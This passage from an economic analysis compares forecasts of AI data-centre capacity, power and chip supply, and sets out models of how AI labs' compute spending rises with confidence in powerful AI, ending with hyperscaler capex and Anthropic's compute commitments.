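Patel thinks $10 billion would get Zeiss to expand faster, but that every other company in the supply chain would have to be paid to expand too. He doesn't expect this before 2029 because capital is short. He expects AI capex of about $2 trillion in 2027, while the labs earn only hundreds of billions. Lack of capital is not a convincing reason in Zeiss's case, since $10 billion is only half a percent of that capex. ASML raised its plans within months of Patel's March forecast, as its customers raised theirs, which suggests that doubt about demand was a bigger obstacle than lack of money. A lab that was sure powerful AI would arrive in 2030 could do a lot by paying suppliers to expand now, but hardly any of the new capacity would be ready in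 time if powerful AI were expected in 2028.

### Power, workers and local opposition

In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that power would be the first constraint on the growth of training runs up to 2030, followed by chips. It expected total US data centre capacity to grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW. Other uses would need 60 GW of that, leaving about 30 GW for AI in 2030. But by Patel's count, the United States is adding 20 GW for AI in 2026 alone.

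Epoch AI called its estimate conservative because it relied on the growth that utilities and forecasters expected. It noted that a buyer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more power within three to five years. Many builders now get power faster by generating it on site with small gas turbines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels and batteries, instead of waiting for a grid connection. Patel expects about half of the capacity added at the end of the decade to get its power this way.

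Alternatives to large gas plants cost more, but power is a small part of the cost of a data centre. A large gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks data centre builders can afford $3,500. For a gigawatt, the difference is $2 billion, or 4% of the cost of the chips and other equipment. The grid could also supply much more power than it does now. Utilities keep about a fifth of its capacity for a few very hot days a year. With enough batteries to cover peak demand on those days, they could sell another 200 GW to data centres, though regulation makes this difficult.

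Workers are harder to find. OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 people working on it. At that rate, building 100 GW in a year would take more than 400,000 workers, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Higher wages attract some people from other work, and builders are starting to order whole rows of servers already fitted with cooling and wiring, often from factories in Asia. Patel considers labour a very large constraint but thinks builders can overcome it in time.

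Local opposition may be the obstacle that money does least to overcome. In August, Patel said in passing, without giving details, that New York was banning data centres, that Texas was holding moratoriums, and that Ohio was trying to make builders pay the property taxes of everyone nearby. In March he had recommended remote parts of Texas for avoiding red tape, so opposition may have grown quickly. A builder can afford to pay the neighbours' taxes, but if a state bans data centres, the builder has to start again elsewhere and may lose a year or more. Patel says construction is speeding up in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India.

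Chips also take time to get from the factory to their first use, and a lab in a hurry could shorten this wait. The world's stock of chips is nearly tripling each year, so cutting the wait from six months to three would give a one-time increase of over a quarter in the number of chips in use, without any extra production.

### How much the world will add each year

Patel's forecast of new AI capacity comes from tracking data centres, fabs and equipment orders. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a different forecast in *We are near the end of the exponential*, an early 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

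| Year | Dylan Patel (GW added) | Amodei (GW added) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 10–15 |
| 2027 | 50 | 30–40 |
| 2028 | About 70 | 100 |
| 2029 | 90–100 | 300 |

Patel counts only equipment power. Amodei probably does too, since he gives the same yearly cost per gigawatt. So different definitions of a gigawatt don't seem to explain why Amodei's 2026 figure is less than half of Patel's.

Chip sales support Patel. About 13 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were sold that year, assuming the total tripled. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, 2026 would add about 33 million H100e, or 28 GW at the efficiency of GB200s. The 13 million H100e sold in 2025 use about 13 GW, which is within Amodei's range for 2026. Amodei, who said he was doing the sums in his head, may have been thinking of the 2025 figure or counting only chips for frontier AI.

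Amodei assumes that additions triple each year, while Patel expects them to rise by about 20 GW a year because of the limits on fabs. Their totals for 2026 to 2028 happen to be almost the same, at 140 to 155 GW for Amodei and 150 GW for Patel.

The estimates for 2029 are far apart, and Amodei's 300 GW looks unachievable. At Patel's ratio, it would require more than 1,000 EUV machines. ASML's current plans imply about 650 by then, some of which will be making chips for phones and PCs. Faster machines could narrow the gap, but 300 GW would still cost about $15 trillion in a single year at $50 billion per gigawatt, not counting new power plants.

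Even Patel's slower path would add a great deal of compute, because each new gigawatt provides more than earlier ones did. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that chips did 28% more arithmetic per watt each year. If efficiency keeps rising by 28% to 40% a year, the compute added each year would slightly more than double in 2027 and slightly less than double in 2028. The world's stock of compute would grow about 2.7-fold in 2026, 2.4-fold in 2027 and 2.1-fold in 2028. A forecaster who assumes that the stock keeps tripling each year would overestimate it about twofold by the end of 2028.

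These totals include China, where Patel thinks additions could reach 50 GW in 2029. He estimates that this would provide only as much compute as about 20 GW of American chips, and US labs are unlikely to get any of it.

Patel's forecast for the two largest labs has risen quickly. In March he expected each to have about 10 GW at the end of 2027. In August he expected them to take 40% to 50% of 2027's 50 GW, which would bring each to between 15 and 17.5 GW if they split it equally. A lab that decided in December 2026 to deploy more than this could hardly increase the world's supply before 2028, so it would have to take the extra chips from other buyers.

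### A national project as the upper case

A government could take chips that a lab cannot buy. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) imagine the US government pooling the country's private AI compute and spending as large a share of GDP on it as it spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Apollo spending peaked at about 0.8% of GDP, equivalent to $244 billion a year in 2025.

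They estimate the result in two ways. First, they start from the budget, assuming three years of spending at the Apollo rate, with 80% going to hardware whose performance per dollar improves by 30% each year. If all the chips were then used for one 100-day training run, the run would total 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The second way extrapolates Nvidia's sales to US customers, which gives 27 million H100e by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho put the resulting run at about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the utilisation of 40% and 8-bit arithmetic that they use in the first calculation, it comes out lower:

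$$27\times10^{6}\times 1.98\times10^{15}\times 0.4\times 8.64\times10^{6}\approx 1.8\times10^{29}$$

The last factor is the number of seconds in 100 days. The product is close to the headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected a training run of that size to be feasible by 2030, so the project would bring it forward by two to three years.

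Their figure for power, 7.4 GW, is probably too low. They assume that a server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts and that cooling and other overheads add 10%. At that rate, 27 million H100s would need

$$27\times10^{6}\times\frac{10{,}200\text{ W}}{8}\times1.1\approx 38\text{ GW}$$

Berg and Ho assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, it would take almost five years to get from 38 GW to 7.4 GW, but the project would buy most of its chips within three years. They also list the 40% utilisation among their power assumptions. Multiplying 38 GW by 40% gives 15 GW, and two years of efficiency gains reduce that to about 7.5 GW, so they probably reached their figure this way.

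But a chip waiting for data still draws much of its normal power, so low utilisation does not cut power use in proportion. The site also has to be able to supply the full load. Without the reduction for low utilisation, the project would need about 18.5 GW. With GB200s, the equipment alone would need about 22 GW.

Berg and Ho planned to supply their 7.4 GW from 8.8 GW of new gas plants due in 2027, which would not be enough for 18.5 GW. The country is adding about 20 GW of AI capacity in 2026, so it could provide the power, but probably not at one site. The project would have to spread training across many sites or build much more generation in one place. At the high price of $3,500 per kilowatt, 18.5 GW of generation would cost $65 billion, about 9% of three years' spending at the Apollo rate.

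Private companies already spend more than the budget. Patel put spending on US data centres in 2026 at nearly $1 trillion, about four times the Apollo figure. If the United States has 70% of the world's running compute, roughly its share of new capacity, it will have about 29 million H100e at the end of 2026. That is slightly more than Berg and Ho expected a national project to have at the end of 2027.

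A government could now contribute the power to pool the country's AI chips in one project. At the end of 2026, a project with all of them would have about five times as much compute as OpenAI, if OpenAI has 5.5 million H100e. Berg and Ho similarly estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. No lab could buy that much within a year, because most of the chips are committed under long contracts.

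Five is an upper limit, because reaching it would mean shutting down every other use of AI in the country, including the services that pay for the chips. A project on this scale would also need months of smaller test runs before it could use all its compute for one model. If a war over Taiwan prompted the project, it might get few new chips, since TSMC makes most of them there.

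## Models of how spending rises with belief in powerful AI

Conditional deployment is limited by both supply and willingness to spend. Nobody has measured how willingness to spend changes as a lab's leaders and funders become more confident that powerful AI is near. Forecasters and economists have modelled it instead, with very different results. Depending on the model, growing confidence has little effect until it crosses a threshold, or less than doubles the stock of AI capital, or justifies spending a quarter of the world's output at once. The head of Anthropic argues that a lab can be right about the technology and still go bankrupt if it acts on its belief a year too early.

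### Davidson's threshold

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* starts from the gap between what AI might earn and what people were spending on it. Suppose AI automates 20% of cognitive tasks and the workers who did them move to the other 80%, so that each remaining task has 1.25 times as many workers. If the stock of capital grows to match, world output rises by about 25%, or $20 trillion a year. In 2022, the market for AI chips was worth about $20 billion a year. Davidson inferred that governments, militaries and the heads of large technology companies did not yet grasp what AI could do, and would at some point "wake up".

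After that, he assumes, money is no longer the limit. Spending grows as fast as the world can make chips and labs can learn to use more of them in one run. His growth rate for spending on the largest run is therefore the sum of two rates:

$$g_{\text{run}}=g_{\text{chips}}+g_{\text{share}}=22\%+75\%=97\%$$

These are continuous rates, so 97% means 2.6-fold growth a year (*e*^0.97). Once the run's share of the world's compute reaches its ceiling, growth slows to the remaining 22%, or 1.25-fold a year.

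The 22% is an average of estimates from three loose analogies. He estimated 15% to 30% from TSMC's revenue growth, 20% to 30% from munitions production in the Second World War, and 10% to 25% from assuming that the number of chip factories could double in the time it takes to build one. He would be surprised if the true figure were below 10% or above 40%.

For the ceiling, Davidson guesses that one run could use at most 10% of the computing the world's chips can do in a year, for example 30% of all chips for four months. He expected the largest run to be one to three orders of magnitude below that when the wake-up came. (The pretraining of Mythos used about 0.2% of a year of the world's compute at the end of 2025, which leaves nearly two.)

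In the body of his draft, he guesses that the share rises tenfold every two years, a rate of about 110%, but his summary uses 75%, or tenfold every three years. If the share has room to grow tenfold, growth at 75% uses up that room in 3.1 years, during which the number of chips in the largest run grows about 20-fold. A thousandfold rise would take nine years, or just over six at 110%. He also thinks the share could conceivably rise a hundredfold in one year if a single buyer took most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia. Labs that enlarge their runs before the wake-up leave less room for such a jump afterwards.

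In this account, belief changes suddenly, and the weakest part is the timing of that change. The computer model built on these estimates places this wake-up at the point when AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Critics found that if users assume the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute, but leave the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks unchanged, the surge in investment arrives about two and a half years earlier, even though no assumption about investors has changed. This happens because the model works out how much compute the easiest tasks need from the gap between the requirements for 20% and full automation, so widening the gap lowers the compute those tasks need.

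Critics also object that the switch to higher spending never reverses. If AI automated the easy tasks and then stalled for lack of good data, investors would probably retreat, and progress would slow further. A rush of money could also bring in investors who cannot tell good projects from bad ones, so each dollar would buy less.

Davidson calls the numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Some of them are odd even given his own evidence. For example, he estimates that the largest training run's share of AI chips grew at about 150% a year from 2012 to 2018. He expects half that rate after the wake-up because he thinks the engineering has become harder.

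A bigger problem for forecasting willingness to spend is that his "spending" means the number of chips. He deliberately ignores the rise in chip prices that a rush of buyers would cause. Anthropic paid two to three times the usual rent for some of its compute in 2026, so if a lab came to expect powerful AI, its bills could grow much faster than 97% even if its number of chips did not. The 97% rate is better read as a forecast of supply under maximum effort, not of how much a lab would pay if it saw a 20% or 40% chance of powerful AI.

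### Desired capital as a function of the odds

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, derive a smooth response. Their AI sector turns capital *K* into output *Y* with productivity *z*:

$$Y=z^{1-\alpha}K^{\alpha}$$

The exponent *α* is capital's share, which they set at one third. Each year there is a chance *p* that productivity jumps by a factor *e^ξ*. Firms have to choose next year's capital before they know whether it will. They keep adding capital until the output they expect from the last unit equals its yearly cost, which is the return *r* that investors require plus depreciation *δ*:

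$$\alpha\left(\frac{z}{K}\right)^{1-\alpha}\left[(1-p)+p\,e^{(1-\alpha)\xi}\right]=r+\delta$$

The bracket is an average over the two possible outcomes. If the jump comes, the same capital becomes *e*^((1−*α*)*ξ*) times as productive at the margin. Solving for *K* gives the capital that firms want:

$$K^*=z\left(\frac{\alpha}{r+\delta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\left[(1-p)+p\,e^{(1-\alpha)\xi}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

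Only the last factor depends on *p*. For a jump of 2.7 and *α* of one third, *e*^((1−*α*)*ξ*) is 2.7^(2/3), or 1.94. At even odds the bracket is 1.47, which raised to the power 1.5 gives 1.78. Firms that go from ruling out a jump to giving it even odds therefore want about 1.8 times as much capital. At a 10% chance the factor is 1.14, so going from 10% to 50% multiplies desired capital by about 1.6. The choice of *α* hardly matters here, since a capital share of one half gives a factor of 1.75 at even odds.

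The size of the jump matters a great deal more. Wachter and Wachter work out what it would take to match the "country of geniuses" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects to see running in a data centre. They treat it as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, which adds about $52 trillion to world output, or 22 times what they expect the AI sector to produce after 2027. Their formula then gives these multiples of the capital that firms would want if they expected no jump:

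| Size of the jump | 10% chance | 30% chance | 50% chance | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 10-fold | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 22-fold | 2.2 | 5.3 | 9.3 | 22 |

A forecaster who asks a lab's leaders only for their probability of powerful AI therefore gets less than half of the information the formula needs. Two boards that both put the probability at 50% could want compute fleets that differ fivefold in size, because one expects powerful AI to be a very good product and the other expects it to be a new labour force.

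### From investment back to belief

Wachter and Wachter mainly run this logic in reverse. They assume that the big technology companies invest sensibly, and ask what those companies must believe. Five firms spent $155 billion on capital in 2022. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter of it wears out each year, they owned $620 billion of it. Between 2024 and 2027 they will have spent about $2,452 billion, partly by forecast. If a jump in productivity came just before 2024, that sum had to raise the stock to its new level in the first year and then cover three more years of wear at that level. The jump that makes the sums balance is

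$$e^{\xi}=\frac{2452/620+0.75}{1.75}\approx 2.7$$

This is the source of the table's 2.7, which measures a jump that managers think has already happened. For 2028 and 2029, the two economists assume a 50% chance of a further jump each year, because that expresses the greatest uncertainty. With those odds, desired capital rises from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion, and firms that could adjust immediately would invest $1,715 billion in 2028 alone.

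Investment data cannot separate the size of a jump from its probability. Firms would want the same 2.7 times as much capital if no jump had happened yet but they saw a 26% chance of a tenfold jump next year, or a 4.5% chance of a hundredfold jump. The paper acknowledges that firms may be spending partly in anticipation of later jumps, which would make the first one smaller. Inferring a lab's beliefs from its spending therefore requires other evidence of whether the lab is sure of a modest gain or betting on an unlikely but enormous one.

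The formula also breaks down if *p* stays high for good. The value of the AI sector is finite only if investors discount the future faster than productivity is expected to grow:

$$1+r>(1-p)+p\,e^{\xi}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p<\frac{r}{e^{\xi}-1}$$

With a required return of 15% and a jump of 2.7 times, a permanent *p* has to stay below about 9%. With a return of 10%, the limit is 5.9%. Above the limit, expected profits grow so fast that their present value is infinite, and no finite plan is best. Wachter and Wachter therefore apply the 50% odds for only two years, then use 4% a year, which they infer from share prices. For a tenfold jump and a 15% return, the limit would be 1.7%, so the model cannot represent investors who expect frequent jumps of that size.

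The model's weakest point when applied to a lab is how easily firms can reverse their investments. If no jump comes in either year and the odds fall back to 4%, desired capital drops to $1,763 billion, but firms still have about $2,225 billion after a year's depreciation. In the simple version of the model, they would sell about $460 billion of equipment at full price, even though every likely buyer would also be trying to sell. In the paper's more realistic version, firms close only a third of the gap each year, so their capital falls more slowly. Neither version allows for a mistake that bankrupts a firm before it has time to adjust, and the target level of capital does not account for that risk.

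### GATE and the $25 trillion answer

A much larger figure comes from GATE, a model of the world economy that Epoch AI released in March 2025. According to the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), investment buys compute and better algorithms, compute lets AI take over a growing share of tasks, and automation raises output, part of which goes back into AI. An imaginary planner decides how much the world consumes and invests to give a typical household the best consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly what will happen in the future.

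Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner's best choice for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, about 24% of world output. The main reason is that full automation would let AI do the work for which the world now pays workers about $50 trillion a year. As a rough guide, spending $25 trillion, or six months of that pay, would be worthwhile if it brought full automation forward by more than six months. The planner therefore spends heavily years before AI produces much.

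They then tested whether more cautious assumptions would lower this figure. Allowing for the fact that AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, since rivals copy their ideas, barely changed the first year's investment. When investors also believed there was a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output. Going from even odds of full automation to certainty thus raises the optimal level of spending about 1.6-fold. In Wachter and Wachter's formula, the same change in odds raises desired capital 1.5-fold for a jump of 2.7. The two models therefore give similar proportional effects for this change in belief, but enormously different levels of spending.

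Epoch AI does not believe the level of spending its GATE model produces. Its launch post, *GATE* (2025), called a similar result "unrealistic" and advised readers not to treat the model's output as precise predictions. One reason it gave is that GATE assumes software can replace workers at every task, including those that would need robots. Potlogea and Ho add that the model leaves out the time businesses take to adopt new technology. With default settings, the model also projected that the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027, which they considered extremely unlikely.

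Potlogea and Ho admit they cannot fully explain why real investors spend so much less. Investors may fear regulation or special taxes on AI profits, dislike odds they cannot calculate, or follow one another. The model may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI might do.

Physical limits alone rule out spending $25 trillion in one year. At Dylan Patel's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, that would buy 500 GW, while he expects the world to add 30 GW in 2026. GATE makes rapid expansion expensive, but as Epoch AI notes, it does not explicitly model the years it takes to build factories one after another.

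GATE's planner also differs from a lab in ways that matter more for willingness to spend. It controls the whole world's savings, has no creditors and cannot go bankrupt. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, points out that a planner's choice would match the market's only if markets were complete and researchers were paid for all the benefits of their ideas. GATE is useful mainly for showing how much powerful AI might be worth to the world as a whole. A lab can spend only the part of that value it expects to capture, and only if it can pay its bills until the money arrives.

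### Amodei and the danger of being a year early

Amodei argued for restraint in spending in February 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's *We are near the end of the exponential*. He gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years, and his hunch was that there was about an even chance it would take only one to three. But he was much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. Large companies need legal reviews, security checks and training before they adopt even a product they want, and a drug that AI invents still has to be tested in trials and manufactured. He thought trillions in revenue might follow one or two years after the technology, or perhaps as many as five.

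A lab has to order data centres one or two years ahead, so it must guess when the revenue to pay for them will arrive. Amodei's example starts from Anthropic's revenue of about $10 billion a year at the beginning of 2026, which had been growing tenfold annually. If that continued, annual revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could therefore order $1 trillion a year of compute from the end of 2027, committing it to $5 trillion over five years. If revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. It would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late.

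The danger depends on what revenue does next. If a lab pays *K* a year for compute, and its revenue starts at *R*₀ and grows *G*-fold a year, the total shortfall by the time revenue catches up with the bill is

$$S=\frac{K\ln(K/R_0)-K+R_0}{\ln G}$$

Applied to Amodei's example, with compute as the lab's only cost, this gives:

| What happens to revenue | Yearly rate at the end of 2027 | Time until it covers the compute | Total shortfall |
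|---|---|---|---|
| Just misses, then keeps growing tenfold | $800 billion | 5 weeks | $10 billion |
| Just misses, then stops growing | $800 billion | Never | $200 billion a year |
| Grows fivefold a year | $250 billion | 10 months | $400 billion |
| Grows tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | 1 year | $610 billion |
| Grows tenfold, but two years late | $10 billion | 2 years | $1,570 billion |

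In the $800 billion case, Anthropic therefore fails only if growth stops or lenders panic. A full-year delay is as dangerous as Amodei says, because at the end of September 2026 Anthropic had $146.6 billion to draw on, less than a quarter of what it would need to survive that delay.

By the same formula, a lab with $150 billion in reserve that wants to survive a one-year delay can commit to spending about $460 billion a year on compute. This fits Amodei's remark that the argument leads to buying hundreds of billions of dollars of compute, not trillions. The calculation does not include the probability of powerful AI, so a board that is 95% sure of it faces the same limit as one that is 60% sure, as long as both refuse to risk the company on when it arrives.

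Buying too little compute also has a cost, which Amodei accepted. He said Anthropic had ordered enough for strong growth but not for another year of tenfold growth. By the third quarter, its annualized revenue was $68 billion, well above what tenfold growth would have produced by then, and it had to rent extra chips at a premium it could afford.

Dwarkesh Patel objected that a lab with a real country of geniuses would not have to wait for cautious customers. If banks and drug companies did not want to hire the geniuses, they could start their own companies or work on better AI. He said he would buy $5 trillion of compute to run them. He also argued that someone who expects them within three years should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029, and that Anthropic was buying more like a company that thinks trillions in revenue are ten years away. Amodei answered that nobody could produce that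 much compute by mid-2027, that the industry was on course for several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029, and that he expected trillions in revenue before 2030.

Patel's argument is strongest for research, because an AI that improves AI needs no outside customer. But the lab would still have to pay landlords and chip suppliers each month, and a start-up run by AI geniuses would take time to earn any cash. The weaker part of Amodei's case is the assumption that a lab cannot get rid of compute it has ordered. If only one lab had misjudged its sales, it could sublet its chips to the others, but it would find no tenants if a delay hit every lab at once.

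### Diminishing returns to research compute

A lab with more chips than its customers need could use the spare ones for research. Amodei expects little benefit from this at large scale, because he thinks progress rises with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling brings the same gain however much it costs. In his example, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on research. Raising research's share to 70% would cost $20 billion and give research 1.4 times as much compute, or about half a doubling. He suggested the lab might do better to spend that money on serving customers or hiring engineers.

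The same reasoning is behind his question to Patel about whether $1 trillion a year of compute would bring much more than $300 billion. Going from $300 billion to $1 trillion is 1.7 doublings and costs an extra $700 billion, while the previous 1.7 doublings, from $90 billion to $300 billion, cost only $210 billion.

But logarithmic returns do not make spending insensitive to belief. Suppose research compute *C* pays off only if powerful AI is within reach, which has probability *p*, and that the payoff is then *v* ln *C*. A lab that can fund any amount will choose *C* to maximise

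$$p\,v\ln C-C$$

and the answer is *C* = *pv*. Research spending rises in proportion to the probability, so a lab that goes from 10% to 50% wants five times as much.

If returns diminish more slowly, desired research compute rises even faster with *p*. With a payoff of *vC^b*, the best *C* is proportional to *p*^(1/(1−*b*)). If the payoff rose in proportion to an AI's time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues' estimate would put *b* at 0.45, and raising *p* from 10% to 50% would increase desired research compute 19-fold. Nobody knows which curve describes the value of research to a lab, and the difference between a fivefold and a 19-fold increase is larger than most disagreements about the odds.

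Patel said that the returns on a genius, though diminishing, could still be quite high. He also asked why research should get a fixed half of compute if a larger share would speed up progress. Amodei replied that a lab that spent everything on training would have no revenue, could not raise money and could not buy compute the next year. His limit on research therefore comes from the need for funding, and diminishing returns alone would let a confident lab spend far more.

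### Scaling up in stages

Epoch AI expects investors to handle the uncertainty by spending in steps. In 2025 OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute. A thousandfold increase would cost at least $15 trillion, and investors would lose all of it if AI then proved unprofitable. With three tenfold increases, they could see the results of each before paying for the next. If the first disappointed, they would have spent only about 1% of the full sum.

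In early 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in a single step, and investors and chipmakers responded with disbelief.

Whether to take small steps depends on what the delay would cost. Suppose a lab can buy $1,500 billion of compute now, or buy $150 billion, see what it earns and then decide on the rest. If powerful AI is not coming, waiting saves it $1,350 billion, which is *S*. If powerful AI is coming, waiting costs it *D* in lost profits. Buying everything now is better when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*S*, or

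$$p>\frac{S}{S+D}$$

If the delay would cost $1.35 trillion, the lab should buy everything once it is more than 50% sure. If the delay would cost $5 trillion, 21% is enough, and if it would cost only $150 billion, the lab should wait until it is 90% sure. A funder who reasons this way will increase spending cautiously for years and then suddenly commit a great deal, much as Davidson's actors do when they wake up. Unlike Davidson's account, this calculation gives a reason for where the threshold lies, but it assumes that the first step settles the question and that the lab cannot resell what it bought.

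Investing in steps also takes time. Epoch AI's rule for lead times gives 3.7 years for a $150 billion investment, 4.7 for $1.5 trillion and 5.7 for $15 trillion. Taken one after another, the three steps would last 14 years, while investing the whole amount at once would take under six. The rule overstated how long labs needed in 2026, but even if each lead time were half as long, the steps would take seven years, and an investor who expects powerful AI in three years would get the results of the second step too late to use them.

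Epoch AI acknowledges that investors may not need to wait for sales. Each step could follow the last much sooner if tests of AI systems came to predict economic value well, or if researchers found a reliable law linking compute to productivity.

### Rivals, funders and contracts

When Amodei doubted that $1 trillion of compute would bring much more than $300 billion, Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first. In a race, a lab that orders too much compute can still run out of cash, but one that orders too little may lose its revenue if customers switch to whichever model is best. Because either mistake could ruin the lab, its estimate of the odds starts to matter again. A race also raises the cost of waiting, *D*, so a funder needs less confidence before it abandons small steps.

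Competition distorts estimates of firms' beliefs based on their investment. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 result by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz that when the winner takes the whole market, each firm invests as if it had a good chance of winning, and together they invest more than would be best for them as a group. An estimate based only on total investment would therefore overstate the jump that the firms expect. For individual companies, the formula gives jumps ranging from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, so the industry-wide figure of 2.7-fold does not reflect a belief they all share.

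For GATE, Golub notes that overinvestment by firms hoping for monopoly profits would act like a subsidy to research. But competition also lowers prices, so each lab would capture less of the $50 trillion that makes the planner spend so much. In Davidson's account, a race divides the world's chips among labs but cannot make the supply grow faster, because it is already at its limit. If three labs equally shared the 10% of world compute that he allows for one run, each would reach its ceiling about a year and a half sooner, with a run a third as large.

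Outside money matters most in Amodei's case. A lab that wants to survive a one-year delay can order $460 billion a year with $150 billion in reserve, $600 billion with $250 billion, and the full $1 trillion with $610 billion. Funders who promise money in advance therefore raise a lab's willingness to spend even if nobody's view of AI changes. A lab inside a profitable company such as Google already has some of this protection. But the promise has to hold through a year of missing revenue, when outside investors are most likely to leave.

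Wachter and Wachter assume that investors will supply any amount at a fixed return, so funders affect desired capital only through the return they require. If nervous investors required 25% instead of 15%, desired capital would fall by 28%. Even odds of a 2.7-fold jump would then raise desired capital to 1.3 times its original level, instead of 1.8 times. GATE's planner already has the world's savings, so more funding would change nothing. Davidson's actors include governments and investors as well as labs, so money arrives as soon as they recognize AI's potential. Altman's failed attempt to raise money suggests that a lab can recognize this potential years before its funders do.

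Shorter contracts would give a lab little protection against a bad year, because the cloud company takes on the risk and charges for it. If Amodei's lab could cancel its $1 trillion a year of compute on 90 days' notice at the usual price, and gave notice on the first day of a year-long delay, it would lose about $215 billion instead of $610 billion. But in 2026 compute on such terms cost two to three times the usual price. At that price, the lab would lose between $465 billion and $715 billion on the same chips during the notice period alone.

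In Wachter and Wachter's simple version, firms can shed capital freely, so shorter contracts would only bring reality closer to the model. Shorter contracts would not change GATE's results, because its planner bears the loss whoever signs the contract. In Davidson's model, they would free labs' chips sooner, let the largest run reach its ceiling faster, and make funders less wary of large steps. A lab that can return most of its chips after a disappointing quarter saves less by waiting, so *S* falls and the lab needs less confidence to commit to the full amount.

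## What labs have done as their expectations rose

The models' results differ so much that actual spending should help in choosing between them. Spending on compute has risen very fast since 2023, while lab leaders have kept saying that powerful AI is close. But revenue, share prices and competition have also increased, and any of them could explain the rise in spending.

### The capex record

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle build most of the data centres that AI runs on. Wachter and Wachter compiled the five companies' capital spending from company accounts and, for 2026, mainly from forecasts the companies had given by June.

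| Capex ($ billion) | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | **155** |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | **150** |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | **226** |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | **381** |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | **755** |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | **1,090** |

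The total hardly changed in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. It then grew by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and the forecasts imply growth of 98% in 2026. That would bring it from 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 to 2.4% in 2026, well above the 1.5% that telecoms investment reached in the late 1990s. The totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses.

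The doubling in 2026 is probably a little overstated, because Microsoft's figures up to 2025 are for years ending in June and its 2026 figure comes from analysts. Without Microsoft, the increase is 84%. But companies have been raising their forecasts. In February, Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reported that Meta expected to spend at most $135 billion. By June, $135 billion was the middle of Meta's forecast range. In August, Dylan Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, put AI capex by all companies at a little over $1 trillion for the year.

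The 2027 row is less certain because no company had given an official forecast for that year. Wachter and Wachter built it from evidence such as the value of Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet started, which grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

Capex is only an indirect guide to what labs want. Oracle's capex grew the most, about ninefold from 2024 to 2026, but Oracle has no frontier lab. It builds for customers, so its spending depends on the contracts they sign. Adding capex to labs' commitments also counts some spending twice. A data centre that Amazon builds for Anthropic, for example, is included in both Amazon's capex and Anthropic's commitments.

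### How firm the labs' commitments are

Anthropic's filing of November 2, 2026 listed $895.4 billion in future purchases and leases, mostly for compute. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. Counts from the original October filing varied widely. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gave at least $475 billion for cloud compute and up to $750 billion with leases, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion.

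Anthropic could get out of some of its commitments. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total is subject to contractual conditions or termination rights. The SpaceX agreements, worth up to $120.5 billion and cancellable on 90 days' notice, probably account for much of that. But Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). It pays only as the capacity arrives, so if a data centre is late, the payments are too.

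The total also excludes $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments that Anthropic does not count as commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

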